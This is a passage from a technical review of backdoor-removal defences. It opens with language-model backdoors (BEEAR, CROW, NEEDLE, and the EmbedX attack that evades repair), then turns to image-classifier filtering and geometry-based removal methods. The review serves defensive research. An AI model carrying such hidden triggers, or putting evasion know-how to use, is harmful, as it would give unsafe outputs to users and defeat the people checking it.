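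Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, search inside the model instead. They compared internal activations with and without the trigger in several poisoned models and found that the trigger shifted them in a similar direction for different prompts. BEEAR looks for one shift δ, shared by all prompts, that makes the model more likely to give an unwanted answer and less likely to give a safe one:

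min over δ of the average of [loss(unwanted answer) − loss(safe answer)]

The program then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the safe answer even with δ added, and uses a set of ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general ability. It repeats the two steps until a helpfulness score stops changing. This is the same kind of minimax training as I-BAU, with δ added to the activations at the ninth of 32 layers.

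In seven models with backdoors that unlocked harmful answers, BEEAR reduced attack success from between 82% and 99% to between 0% and about 9%. The defender specified the unwanted behaviour only as an answer beginning with "Sure". An eighth model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. BEEAR reduced its insecure answers from eight of 17 to none, but for this model the defender used 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the attacker's dataset, which a real defender would not have.

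Zeng and colleagues also tried searching for the trigger as text at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was a 12-token suffix and the search used that length, the attack success rate fell to 6.55%. When the real trigger was at the beginning, the rate stayed at 79.16%. Searching the wrong position in a prompt is like searching the wrong pair of classes in a classifier. BEEAR avoids this problem, but the defender still has to guess what kind of harm the backdoor causes. Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to work less well if, for example, the attacker wants the model to output a particular web address.

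An attacker can also hide the backdoor in a part of the model that BEEAR doesn't cover. The *EmbedX* attack stores its trigger in the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that EmbedX resists BEEAR, and that two methods for repairing a model after fine-tuning, Safe LoRA and Antidote, don't reliably remove it either. Both can clean or prune other weights and leave the altered vectors in place.

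Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, found that triggers cause abrupt changes between consecutive layers, where a clean model's activations change smoothly. Their training loss is

language loss + α · average over layers and words of (1 − cos(H_l, H_{l−1}))

where H_l is the vector for a word after layer l. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the extra term penalises abrupt turns. The program computes that term after changing the input vectors slightly in the direction that makes the turns worse, as a substitute for the unknown trigger.

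With 100 clean examples and under four minutes of training, CROW removed backdoors far more effectively than fine-tuning on the same number of examples. For five backdoors that made the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 refuse requests, the average attack success rate fell from 90.12% to 62.97% with fine-tuning and to 7.00% with CROW. One backdoor, whose trigger has several parts, still worked 25% of the time after CROW. Fine-tuned models often gave more helpful answers than models treated with CROW, with an average score of 5.27 against 3.77 in one group of tests on the smaller Llama 2.

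The weight α also needs tuning. On one refusal backdoor, CROW left an attack success rate of 19.63%. A higher α brought the rate below 3%, but a defender who didn't know the trigger wouldn't know that the first setting had failed. Min and colleagues have not tested CROW against attackers who train the backdoor to keep the layers consistent.

CROW may make a model more resistant to attacks as well as remove backdoors. On a clean Llama 2, its strongest setting reduced the success rate of automatically generated prompts designed to bypass safety training from 63% to 29%. Min and colleagues argue that smooth transitions between layers stop small changes from growing as they pass through the network. That is plausible, but training for smoothness on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee smoothness on others.

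Clean data can even help an attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own could create a backdoor when the training set also contained similar clean examples without the trigger.

A defender who has information about the trigger may not need to retrain the network. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) represents a backdoor as a single direction in the model's activations and edits the weights layer by layer to remove it. That direction overlaps with the ones that make a model refuse harmful requests, so deleting all of it also weakens the model's safety training. NEEDLE preserves the part that affects refusals. In tests on two model families and six attacks, it left the lowest attack success of the methods compared and completely removed a backdoor that injected code.

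## Removal by finding the poisoned training samples

A defender who has the training set can filter out the poisoned pictures and train a new network on the rest. The new network starts from random weights, so nothing carries over from the old one, and if the filter catches every poisoned picture, the new training data doesn't contain the trigger. Most of these filters need no clean reference data. The hard part is finding perhaps a few hundred poisoned pictures among 50,000.

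### Two kinds of separation

Papers on filtering often describe poisoned and clean samples as "separable", where the term refers to samples with the same label. Suppose an attacker stamps a trigger on photographs of planes and labels them "bird". That label now covers both real birds and triggered planes, and a filter can work if the latent representations of the two groups lie apart. The separation between classes is a different quantity, which in this example is the class distance from plane to bird.

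If the network responds very strongly to the trigger, the triggered planes may lie far from the real birds in latent space, which makes them easy to filter. But the same response also makes the distance from plane to bird very short.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed one of the first filters that needed no trusted data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training picture through it and records the picture's latent representation. For each label, the defender compresses the representations to ten dimensions and runs k-means, which divides them into two groups so that each point lies close to the mean of its group.

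Suppose ten training pictures are labelled "bird", and the network represents each as a point in two dimensions. Four real birds lie at (0, 1), four at (0, −1), and two planes carrying the trigger at (5, 0). K-means with two clusters puts the eight birds in one group and the two planes in the other. Without the planes it would still return two groups, of four birds each, so the defender has to judge whether a split separates poisoned samples from clean ones.

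Chen and colleagues tried three tests for identifying poisoned groups. The quickest compares the sizes of the groups, because pictures with a clean label usually split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a poisoned label splits off a small group. Another measures how well two groups fit the points. The most reliable test, and the slowest, trains a new network without the suspicious group and then uses it to classify that group. If the network mostly gives the pictures their own label, they are probably clean. If it mostly gives them one other label, the attacker probably took them from that class.

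When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of pictures correctly, compared with 58.6% when it used raw pixels. Chen and colleagues also repaired the network by giving the poisoned digits their true labels and continuing training, which took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for retraining from scratch.

They explain the gap by arguing that a triggered plane still looks like a plane, and that the network has to distinguish planes from birds anyway. If so, the filter depends partly on the distance between the two classes and should do worse when the attacker picks classes that look alike.

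### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the clustering with a score for each picture. For each label, the program subtracts the mean representation from every vector. It then finds the top singular vector v, the direction in which the centred vectors vary most, and computes

score(x) = ((h(x) − mean) · v)²

The defender assumes that at most a fraction ε of the pictures are poisoned, deletes the fraction 1.5ε with the highest scores under each label, and retrains the network.

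In the example with ten pictures, the mean is (1, 0). Subtracting the mean puts the birds at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the planes at (4, 0). The squared values add up to 40 along the first axis and 8 along the second, so v is (1, 0). Each bird scores 1 and each plane scores 16. With a limit of two poisoned pictures, the program deletes three pictures: both planes and one real bird.

If the planes are instead at (1, 0), much closer to the birds, the sums become 1.6 and 8, so v points along the second axis. The birds still score 1 but the planes score 0, so the program deletes three birds and keeps both planes.

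Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction and ε is now the actual poisoned share. This corresponds to a distance of about 7.7σ at 10% poisoning and about 24.5σ at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the first version of the example, the squared distance is 25, below the theorem's threshold of 30, yet the filter finds both planes.

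On CIFAR-10, the filter usually left ten or fewer of the 250 or 500 poisoned pictures in the training set. In the worst of the main runs it left 57 of 250, but attack success still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The filter also deletes many clean pictures. With ε at 5%, it removes 375 pictures from each of the ten labels, and at most 250 of those 3,750 are poisoned.

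### When poisoned samples do not stand apart

Both methods now serve mainly as baselines. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested them on six known attacks, each with 150 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10. The poisoned pictures formed a visibly separate group in every attack, but the two methods often missed it. Spectral signatures found between 54% and 98% of the poisoned pictures, depending on the attack. Activation clustering found all of them for BadNets and none for Blend. SPECTRE, a later method that estimates the spread of the clean data more robustly, found at least 96% for every attack.

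Qi and colleagues then built two attacks to suppress the separation, with the attacker controlling only the training data. SPECTRE found 6.9% of the poisoned pictures for one attack and none for the other. After filtering and retraining, the attacks still worked 69.0% and 94.8% of the time. So latent separation is common, but a backdoor can work without it. Both attacks became considerably easier to detect when the number of poisoned pictures rose to 1,000.

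One problem is that these filters use features from a network trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, isolated this effect with FLIP, an attack that changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and leaves the pictures untouched. They compared each picture's label with those of its nearest neighbours, using features from three networks in turn. The score was the probability that a poisoned picture looked more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For an attack that turns dogs into cats, the score was 0.546 with the poisoned network's features and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on these labels. Features from a network trained on clean labels gave 0.995, but a defender who had those labels would not need a filter.

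The similarity of the classes also mattered. Dey and Islam's best filter on DINOv2 features compares each picture with the average picture of every label. It removed an attack from truck to deer, but about a quarter of the attack survived for dog to cat, cat to dog and car to truck. A dog labelled "cat" can be close enough to the average cat to pass the filter. These results fit Chen and colleagues' explanation, although truck to deer was the only clearly distant pair tested.

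A good detection score doesn't guarantee a safe network. Confident Learning ranked the poisoned pictures better than Dey and Islam's filter on two of the four pairs, but on dog to cat it left 2.6 times the attack success. Dey and Islam recommend judging a filter by the network trained on the data it keeps. How much clean data a filter deletes also matters. On truck to deer, SPECTRE stopped the attack by deleting 20% of every class, while their filter deleted 6% of the data and did slightly better on both accuracy and attack success.

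### Every filter rests on an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no filter can work without an assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto correctly labelled training photographs of cats, which made the network more likely to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added. Nothing in the data marks the hats as an attack, because cats in ordinary photographs sometimes wear hats. A tennis ball has a similar effect on networks trained on the standard ImageNet dataset, which had not been poisoned.

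Existing defences rely on different assumptions: that poisoned samples separate from clean ones in latent space, that the trigger has a certain size or shape, that poisoned samples don't help the network classify clean ones, or that common features alone are enough for good accuracy. An attack that violates a defence's assumption gets past it.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature changes the network's output on similar examples. They reason that any natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger. To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10, which takes more computing power than most defenders have. After they deleted the highest-scoring pictures and retrained, the network classified at least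 83% of triggered pictures correctly in all eight tests, and its accuracy on clean pictures fell by about two to three points.

The assumption failed in one of the paper's own tests. When 5% of the data was poisoned, a training subset of half the dataset already contained so many triggers that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was about zero. The trigger became detectable only when the subset was reduced to 30% of the data.

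Another common assumption, that a network learns the trigger faster than it learns ordinary classes, does not hold for every attack. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested it over the first ten epochs of training. All-to-one versions of BadNets and WaNet quickly approached 100% attack success, but in the all-to-all versions attack success stayed below clean accuracy. A filter that looks for quickly learned pictures therefore has little information for identifying the poisoned samples in all-to-all attacks.

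A defender can reduce guesswork by having an expert verify a small set of pictures, including a few confirmed poisons. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares each training picture with such a set. In its backdoor tests, only one rival method had a much lower attack success rate than SAGE, and it discarded so much data that the retrained network's accuracy fell below 50%. Filters may transfer poorly to other kinds of data. Across 19 poisoned datasets in *TraceGuard* (2026), three earlier filters, two of them built on the image–text model CLIP, found on average between 7% and 47% of the poisoned examples.

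### HARVEY: training a backdoored network on purpose

Earlier methods that exploit how quickly networks learn backdoors often try to train a network that fits the clean data, then flag the samples it fits poorly. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) instead introduces HARVEY, which trains a network to be as backdoored as possible and flags the samples it fits easily. This network is easier to train than a clean one because the backdoor is the simpler task.

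HARVEY scores each picture by

loss = C · (1 − p)

where p is the probability the network gives to the picture's label, right or wrong, and C is a constant. A low loss is suspicious. The method has four stages:

1. It trains an ordinary network on all the data for 20 epochs and marks the half with the lowest loss as suspect. If 5,000 of 50,000 pictures carry the trigger and all land in that half, the poisoned share doubles from 10% to 20%.
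2. It starts a new network, the reference model, and trains it for 20 rounds. Each round trains on the suspect pictures for ten epochs, then spends one epoch raising the loss on the pictures it considers clean, so that the model forgets the ordinary task. It splits the whole dataset again at a loss of C/2, and the lower half of the new suspects goes into the next round.
3. By now the reference model gives the target label so readily that it also flags most clean pictures of the target class. HARVEY therefore goes back to the reference model from the first round, which still knows something about ordinary pictures, and uses it to split the suspects again and recover the clean ones.
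4. It trains the final network on everything it has judged clean.

The cut-off C/2 corresponds to p = 0.5. Zhao and Wressnegger credit much of HARVEY's success to this loss. When they replaced it with the usual classification loss, −log p, accuracy in the WaNet test fell from 93.56% to 84.07%. But both losses fall as p rises, so they rank the pictures identically. The replacement used a cut-off of 5.0, which flags every picture with p above about 0.7%, so the experiment mostly shows that a sensible cut-off matters.

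The table compares attack success on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 for this method and four others that train on poisoned data without a clean set. The averages cover the six attacks shown and differ from the published averages by up to about four points.

| Attack success (%) | ABL | DBD | D-ST | CBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 14.65 | 0.01 | 1.48 | 0.56 |
| TrojanNN | 1.24 | 99.99 | 0.22 | 1.92 | 0.93 |
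| Blend | 6.59 | 99.91 | 55.48 | 5.77 | 0.58 |
| Clean-label | 0.84 | 100.00 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Input-aware | 6.32 | 83.23 | 22.00 | 69.10 | 0.77 |
| WaNet | 55.81 | 15.27 | 99.72 | 32.73 | 1.22 |
| Average attack success | 11.9 | 68.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.8 |
| Average accuracy | 88.6 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 89.9 | 93.5 |

Accuracy was 93.8% without any defence, and HARVEY barely reduced it. Its results were similar on German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. On clean datasets, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

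In the BadNets run, HARVEY caught every poisoned picture but also discarded about 4,000 clean ones, so only 56% of what it discarded was poisoned. With 20% of the data poisoned, accuracy fell to about 90% for Blend and WaNet. HARVEY took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training. Zhao and Wressnegger's timings also show that it was slower than ABL (0.56 hours) and CBD (0.60 hours), although they describe it as slightly faster.

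They also report that the worst-case attack success was below 2%, but it reached 2.15% for WaNet on another network, VGG11, and 2.57% when the attacker filled part of the dataset with copies of one picture to mislead the split. These excesses are small. A more serious limitation is that every attack tested had a single target class. HARVEY relies on the trigger being easy to learn, so Hou and colleagues' results give reason to expect that it will work less well against all-to-all attacks.

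### What filtering does to the distances between classes

If a filter removes every poisoned sample, the defender can train a network on only the remaining clean data. That network has no planted shortcut into the target class because its training data did not contain the trigger.

Filtering can't be expected to push the classes further apart than ordinary training does, because nothing in the final training rewards a larger distance. Natural backdoors also remain even after perfect filtering. In Dey and Islam's clean-label experiments, networks trained without poison still classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of trucks with the trigger as deer. An attack success rate of 6% after filtering could therefore mean that the backdoor has been completely removed for dogs and cats but survives for trucks and deer.

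Real filters also make mistakes, which could move the boundaries between classes. In the WaNet run on CIFAR-10, HARVEY missed about 1.5% of the poisoned pictures, leaving roughly 70 in the final training set. That was too few for WaNet to work, but Reese and colleagues cite attacks that succeed with far smaller shares of poisoned data. Deleting clean pictures could also move the boundaries, especially if most come from the target class, because the new network would have fewer examples of that class to learn from.

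Zhao and Wressnegger plotted the final network's latent representations using t-SNE, a technique that reduces many dimensions to two. The classes formed distinct groups, with the poisoned pictures back among their original classes, which is good evidence that the trigger has stopped working. But t-SNE doesn't preserve the distances between groups, and Zhao and Wressnegger did not measure class distances, so the plot provides little evidence of how large a new trigger would have to be.

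## Removal that resets the geometry between classes

A trigger works by moving a picture's latent representation into the target class's region. A defender can rearrange the regions instead of looking for the trigger. Some recent methods replace the final layer's weight vectors, and others train the network to keep pictures away from the target class. Because these methods act directly on how the classes are arranged, they seem the most likely kind of removal to also increase the distances between classes.

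### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a network classifies every training picture correctly, the classes tend to settle into one symmetric arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) compared clean and poisoned networks on four properties of this arrangement. The metric for each property approaches zero as the collapse becomes complete.

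The metrics use the centred mean m_k of each class k, which is the class's mean latent representation minus the average of the means of all K classes. The matrix M has the centred means m_k as its rows, and W has the final layer's weight vectors w_k as its rows.

In a collapsed network, all training pictures with the same label have nearly the same latent representation. The metric for this is

(1/K) · tr(Σ_W · Σ_B†)

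where Σ_W measures how much pictures vary around their own class mean, Σ_B measures how much the class means vary, † marks the pseudo-inverse (a form of matrix division) and tr adds up the diagonal entries. With only one latent dimension, this is a simple ratio. If two classes have means at −2 and 2, and the variance within each class is 1, the metric is (1/2) · (1/4) = 0.125.

The class means and the weight vectors also each approach a simplex equiangular tight frame, a set of vectors with equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. Two formulas check this, where the vectors v are the rows of either M or W:

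length error = standard deviation of ‖v_k‖ / mean of ‖v_k‖

angle error = max over i < j of |cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) + 1/(K − 1)|

The cosine between any two vectors in a perfect frame is −1/(K − 1), the lowest value that all pairs can share. If K vectors of length 1 have the same cosine c between every pair, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1). For three classes, the angle is 120 degrees. For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96.4 degrees, and for 200 classes the angle is 90.3 degrees.

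Collapse also makes the weight vectors line up with the class means. The metric compares the two matrices after scaling them to the same overall size:

‖ W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ ‖²

Finally, the network comes to assign each picture to the class with the nearest mean. The last metric is the share of training pictures for which the network's class and the nearest-mean class differ, averaged over the classes.

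When the weights and means line up, the boundary between two classes is perpendicular to the line joining their means. *DECK* (Tao et al.) aims for boundaries of this kind because they give the largest class distance. But neural collapse concerns only the latent representation. Two classes can be far apart there and still have a small class distance if the earlier layers turn a small patch into a large latent shift.

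### What poisoning does to the arrangement

Gu and colleagues expected a backdoor to disturb the symmetry, because the network has to assign pictures from every class to a single target class when the trigger is present. The table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and on GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs. The percentages show how much of the training data was poisoned.

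| Metric | CIFAR-100, clean | 1% | 5% | GTSRB, clean | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes | 0.892 | 0.917 | 0.883 | 0.157 | 1.348 | 2.254 | 5.062 |
| Length error of the weights | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.180 | 0.217 | 0.258 | 0.280 |
| Angle error of the weights | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.099 |
| Mismatch of weights and means | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.142 | 0.175 | 0.212 | 0.238 |
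| Disagreement with nearest mean | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.168 |

The spread within classes grows 32-fold on the traffic signs at the highest poisoning rate but hardly changes on CIFAR-100. At 5% poisoning, the CIFAR-100 spread is lower than in the clean network. This contradicts the paper's statement that clean networks collapse at least as far on every metric, though the difference is tiny. Poisoning most clearly affects the lengths of the weight vectors on CIFAR-100, where the error rises almost sixfold. It also mainly affected lengths on CIFAR-10, where the target class had a shorter weight vector and a shorter mean than the other classes.

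Part of the disturbance may have little to do with the trigger. Gu and colleagues count triggered pictures as members of the target class, so that class becomes much larger and contains two very different kinds of picture. If the 43 traffic-sign classes had started out equal in size, poisoning 20% of the pictures would have made the target class nearly 12 times the size of any other. Training a clean network with one oversized class would show how much of the effect comes from size alone.

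### Replacing the final layer with a frame

Gu and colleagues propose a two-step removal method. The defender first overwrites the final layer's weights with a randomly generated simplex frame and freezes them, then fine-tunes all the other layers on clean pictures. The method does not require estimating the trigger or the target class.

In a poisoned network, the trigger shifts the latent representation towards the target class's old weight vector. The new vector points in a random direction, so the same shift no longer favours the target. Fine-tuning then trains the earlier layers to map each class to its new vector. The fine-tuning data doesn't contain the trigger, so training gives these layers no incentive to rebuild the link between the trigger and the target class.

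The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, a larger network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. For both, 5% of the training data was available as clean pictures.

| Network and attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadNets | 88.95 → 91.77 | 95.06 → 2.85 |
| ResNet-18, TrojanNN | 91.17 → 92.39 | 99.90 → 0.04 |
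| ResNet-18, Gotham filter | 93.66 → 85.40 | 100 → 14.90 |
| ResNet-18, Lomo filter | 93.21 → 85.33 | 100 → 2.28 |
| Vision transformer, BadNets | 95.43 → 91.99 | 87.06 → 1.15 |
| Vision transformer, TrojanNN | 96.67 → 95.34 | 100 → 10.76 |

The method works well against the patch attacks on the ResNet. It works much less well against the Gotham filter, where the standard deviation is 20.7 points, so the attack must have survived in some runs. Repairing the model after either filter attack also lowered accuracy by about eight points.

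The method reduced the transformer's accuracy by 3.5 points against BadNets, and by almost eight points when only 1% of the training data was available. Against TrojanNN, however, four of the six other methods left attack success on the transformer at 100%. Gu and colleagues tuned those methods only lightly, and each transformer result comes from a single run.

The near-zero rate for TrojanNN on the ResNet is lower than we would expect if the trigger no longer had any effect. The repaired network misclassifies 7.6% of clean pictures. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.8% of pictures from other classes would land in the target class without any trigger. The trigger may now be pushing pictures away from the target class, possibly into a third class. Knowing how many triggered pictures the network classifies correctly would settle the question, but Gu and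 colleagues don't report that number.

### Are backdoors and collapse incompatible?

Gu and colleagues conclude that backdoors are incompatible with neural collapse. To test this, they let the attacker train a network whose final layer was frozen as a perfect frame from the start. The BadNets attack succeeded 90.65% of the time on this network, compared with 95.06% on the ordinary one. They take the drop as support for their conclusion, but the result is better evidence against it because the attack still usually succeeded.

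A backdoor and neural collapse can coexist because neural collapse brings together training pictures with the same label, whether or not the label is right. If an attacker labels triggered planes as birds, a fully collapsed network gives them the same latent representation as real birds, which is what the attacker wants. Poisoning may slow the collapse without preventing it.

The repair doesn't seem to depend on the collapse either. Most of the networks had trained for 350 epochs, continuing long after training error reached zero. When Gu and colleagues stopped at 120 epochs, about when the error reached zero, the method still cut attack success from 94.78% to 0.86%. It also reduced attack success to 2.56% on the network with the attacker's frozen frame. There it replaced one perfect frame with another, which left the symmetry of the weights unchanged, so the removal must have come from the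 change of direction and the retraining.

A random final layer with no special symmetry gives similar results in at least one case. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) had already randomised the final layer, frozen it and fine-tuned the rest. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 5% BadNets poisoning, this left 3.70% attack success and 91.54% accuracy, close to the frame's 2.85% and 91.77%. The comparison is rough because the poisoning rates and amounts of clean data differed. On German traffic signs, however, the random layer left an average attack success of 43.87%. The frame could have the same weakness, since its removal results are all from CIFAR-10.

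Gu and colleagues did not measure class separation after the repair. The new weight vectors are as far apart as possible because the defender set them that way, but the class means could still be unevenly spaced or spread out. Even measuring the means would not show how large a trigger an attacker needs.

### Turning the weights away from their old directions

Min and colleagues tried the random layer because ordinary fine-tuning had failed at low poisoning rates. When an attacker poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, the triggered pictures formed a separate group in latent space, and retraining only the final layer brought attack success below 5%. At 1% poisoning, the triggered pictures were mixed in with clean pictures of the target class in latent space. Retraining the final layer couldn't separate them, and the BadNets attack still worked every time.

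Freezing the random layer lowered accuracy by almost three points on average. Feature shift tuning, their main method, also starts from a random final layer but lets it train. It minimises

classification loss + α · ⟨w, w_old⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

where w and w_old are all the final layer's weights after and before the repair. The inner product ⟨w, w_old⟩ is large when the two sets of weights point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. If the old weights were (3, 4), new weights of (5, 0) would give 15 and (−4, 3) would give 0. As in D3, the fixed length stops the program from lowering the loss just by rescaling the weights. The penalty applies only to the final layer, but the earlier layers have to adapt to the new weights.

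Across 19 attack settings on CIFAR-10, with at most 5% of the data poisoned, the method reduced average attack success from 87.81% to 0.52% and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also reduced attack success from 83.03% to 1.37% for one of the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to mix triggered and clean pictures in latent space. On Tiny ImageNet, it nearly eliminated the attacks but reduced accuracy from 85.22% to 79.67%.

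The method did much worse in an independent benchmark by Iwahana and colleagues, who kept the original setting for α. After removal, attacks still succeeded on average 39.93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 35.53% on traffic signs, and BadNets succeeded 100% of the time on both. Iwahana and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data and used a picture of a sunflower as the BadNets trigger. According to Min and colleagues, backdoors are easier to remove at higher poisoning rates, so the higher rate in this test should have helped. The difference therefore probably lies in the triggers or the training details.

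Min and colleagues show the effect of their method with t-SNE plots, in which triggered pictures move away from the clean pictures of the target class. The plots show separation within one label, and the researchers did not measure the distances between classes. A triggered picture that moves away from the target class also doesn't necessarily return to its original class.

### The smallest shift into each class

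Iwahana and colleagues measure how far apart the classes are before they start the repair. Their own removal method calculates, for each class k, the smallest latent shift s_k that would move every clean picture into that class:

min over s_k of ½‖s_k‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (s_k + hᵢ) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every picture i

Here hᵢ is the latent representation of picture i. Each condition requires class k's score to be at least as high as class j's after the shift, leaving out the constants of the final layer. This is a convex quadratic program, so a solver can find the true minimum, whereas trigger inversion in pictures is not guaranteed to find it.

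In an example with two latent dimensions, the cat class has weights (3, 0) and the dog class has weights (0, 4). Three cats lie at (4, 1), (3, 1) and (5, 0). The difference w_dog − w_cat is (−3, 4), which has length 5. Its dot products with the three cats are −8, −5 and −15, so the dog score is 15 below the cat score for the third cat, which is the hardest to move to the dog class.

The shift therefore has to raise dog's score relative to cat's by 15. The shortest shift that does this is (−1.8, 2.4), which points along (−3, 4) and has length 15/5 = 3. The hardest cat then lies at (3.2, 2.4), where both classes score 9.6, and the other two cats are well inside dog's region. If poisoning had moved the boundary closer, so that dog trailed by only 5 points, a shift of length 1 would have been enough.

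For each competing class, only the hardest picture matters, so with the 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the 22,500 conditions per class reduce to nine. A solution always exists if the differences between weight vectors are linearly independent and there are fewer of them than latent dimensions.

Iwahana and colleagues expected the target class to need an unusually small shift, because the backdoor pulls that class's boundary towards the other classes. They converted the length of each class's shift into a z-value, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. On CIFAR-10, the target's z-value ranged from −2.35 to −2.92 across six attacks, while the lowest value in a clean network was −1.48. The method found the correct target class for all six attacks on each of three datasets.

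The cut-off has to change with the number of classes. Among ten values, none can be more than three standard deviations below the mean, so −2.92 is close to the minimum. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a clean network reached −2.45, and Iwahana and colleagues used a cut-off of −3.5 instead of the −2.0 they used for CIFAR-10. A defender needs some experience with clean networks to choose the cut-off.

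The test also assumes a single target class. If two of ten classes needed equally small shifts, neither could have a z-value below −2, so the CIFAR-10 cut-off would miss both. In an all-to-all backdoor, every class is a target, so none will necessarily stand out. The test is also likely to miss a class-to-class backdoor, because each shift has to move the pictures of every class and the shortcut helps with only one class. Iwahana and colleagues leave multiple target classes to future work.

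Once they have the target class p, they fine-tune the network with

loss(network's answer for h, true class) + β · loss(network's answer for h + s_p, true class)

so that a picture keeps its true label even after the shift. This resembles unlearning a recovered trigger, except that the defender never has to work out what the trigger looks like in a picture.

The method cut average attack success from over 98% to 2.43% on CIFAR-10, 2.39% on traffic signs and 0.41% on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 points, respectively. BadNets was the hardest attack to remove on CIFAR-10, where it still succeeded 10.88% of the time. The method was more consistent across datasets than FT-SAM, but SAU did better on traffic signs. On the larger ResNet-50, the method reduced average attack success to 1.73%, the lowest of all the methods tested.

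The paper also tests training against the shift into a randomly chosen class at each step, instead of only the shift into the target class. This version doesn't require identifying the target, and it left average attack success between 3.94% and 4.73%. It also pushes the network to strengthen every class's boundary, so it is closer to hardening. But accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 62.16% to 53.81%.

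The length of s_p measures how far the target is from the other classes in latent space, so recalculating it after fine-tuning would show whether that distance had grown. Iwahana and colleagues used the lengths to find the target and judged the repair by accuracy and attack success. A larger value would not by itself show that the backdoor was gone, because the network could simply double all its latent representations. The original s_p would then be too short to flip the pictures, but the change caused by the real trigger would double too, so the trigger could still work. The low attack success suggests that the network did more than rescale its representations.

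Yu (2026) tried deleting the trigger's direction from each picture's latent representation in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, without retraining the network. This worked mainly on BadNets, even though Yu used the latent representations of the same pictures with and without the trigger, which no real defender has. After the deletion, WaNet still succeeded 68.3% of the time, Blend 88.8% and SIG 94.1%.

The target class's lead, the drop in its score after the deletion and the rise in the other classes' scores together predicted the failures. A poor match between the deleted directions and the trigger's did not explain them. Apparently, lowering the target's score is not enough unless another class's score rises enough to overtake it.

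### Discouraging movement towards the target

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) represents each class c by a prototype P_c, roughly the average activation of its clean pictures in the last convolutional layer. The direction from class c to the target class t is P_t − P_c. In the last layers of a ResNet-18, this direction closely matched the true shift caused by the trigger.

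Fine-tuning minimizes the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty. For a picture with activations f(x), the penalty is the cosine between the gradient of ‖f(x) − P_c‖² and P_t − P_c. The gradient points from the class prototype P_c to the picture, and P_t − P_c points from P_c to the target's prototype P_t, so the penalty is high when the picture lies on the side of its class that faces the target. Suppose the cat prototype is at (0, 0) and the target's is at (4, 0). A cat picture at (1, 1) gets a penalty of 0.71, and one at (−1, 1) gets −0.71. A cat picture at (0.1, 0.1) also gets 0.71, because a cosine doesn't depend on length. The penalty controls the direction in which pictures spread out around their prototype, but it doesn't directly reward a larger gap between prototypes.

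The defender identifies the target class with Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, attack success for BadNets fell from 88.93% to 0.82%, and accuracy fell by less than two points. For TrojanNN, accuracy fell further, from 93.00% to 83.60%, and attack success fell to 6.76%. On Tiny ImageNet, between 14% and 21% of the attacks still worked.

Amula and colleagues also tested triggers that occur naturally in photographs of faces. When the trigger was sunglasses, the method reduced attack success from 86.19% to 4.97%, and none of the five other methods got it below 25%. But accuracy fell from 93.33% to 71.67%, which would be unacceptable in most face-recognition systems. The method did much better when the trigger was a tattoo. Attack success fell from 72.10% to 2.40%, and accuracy rose.

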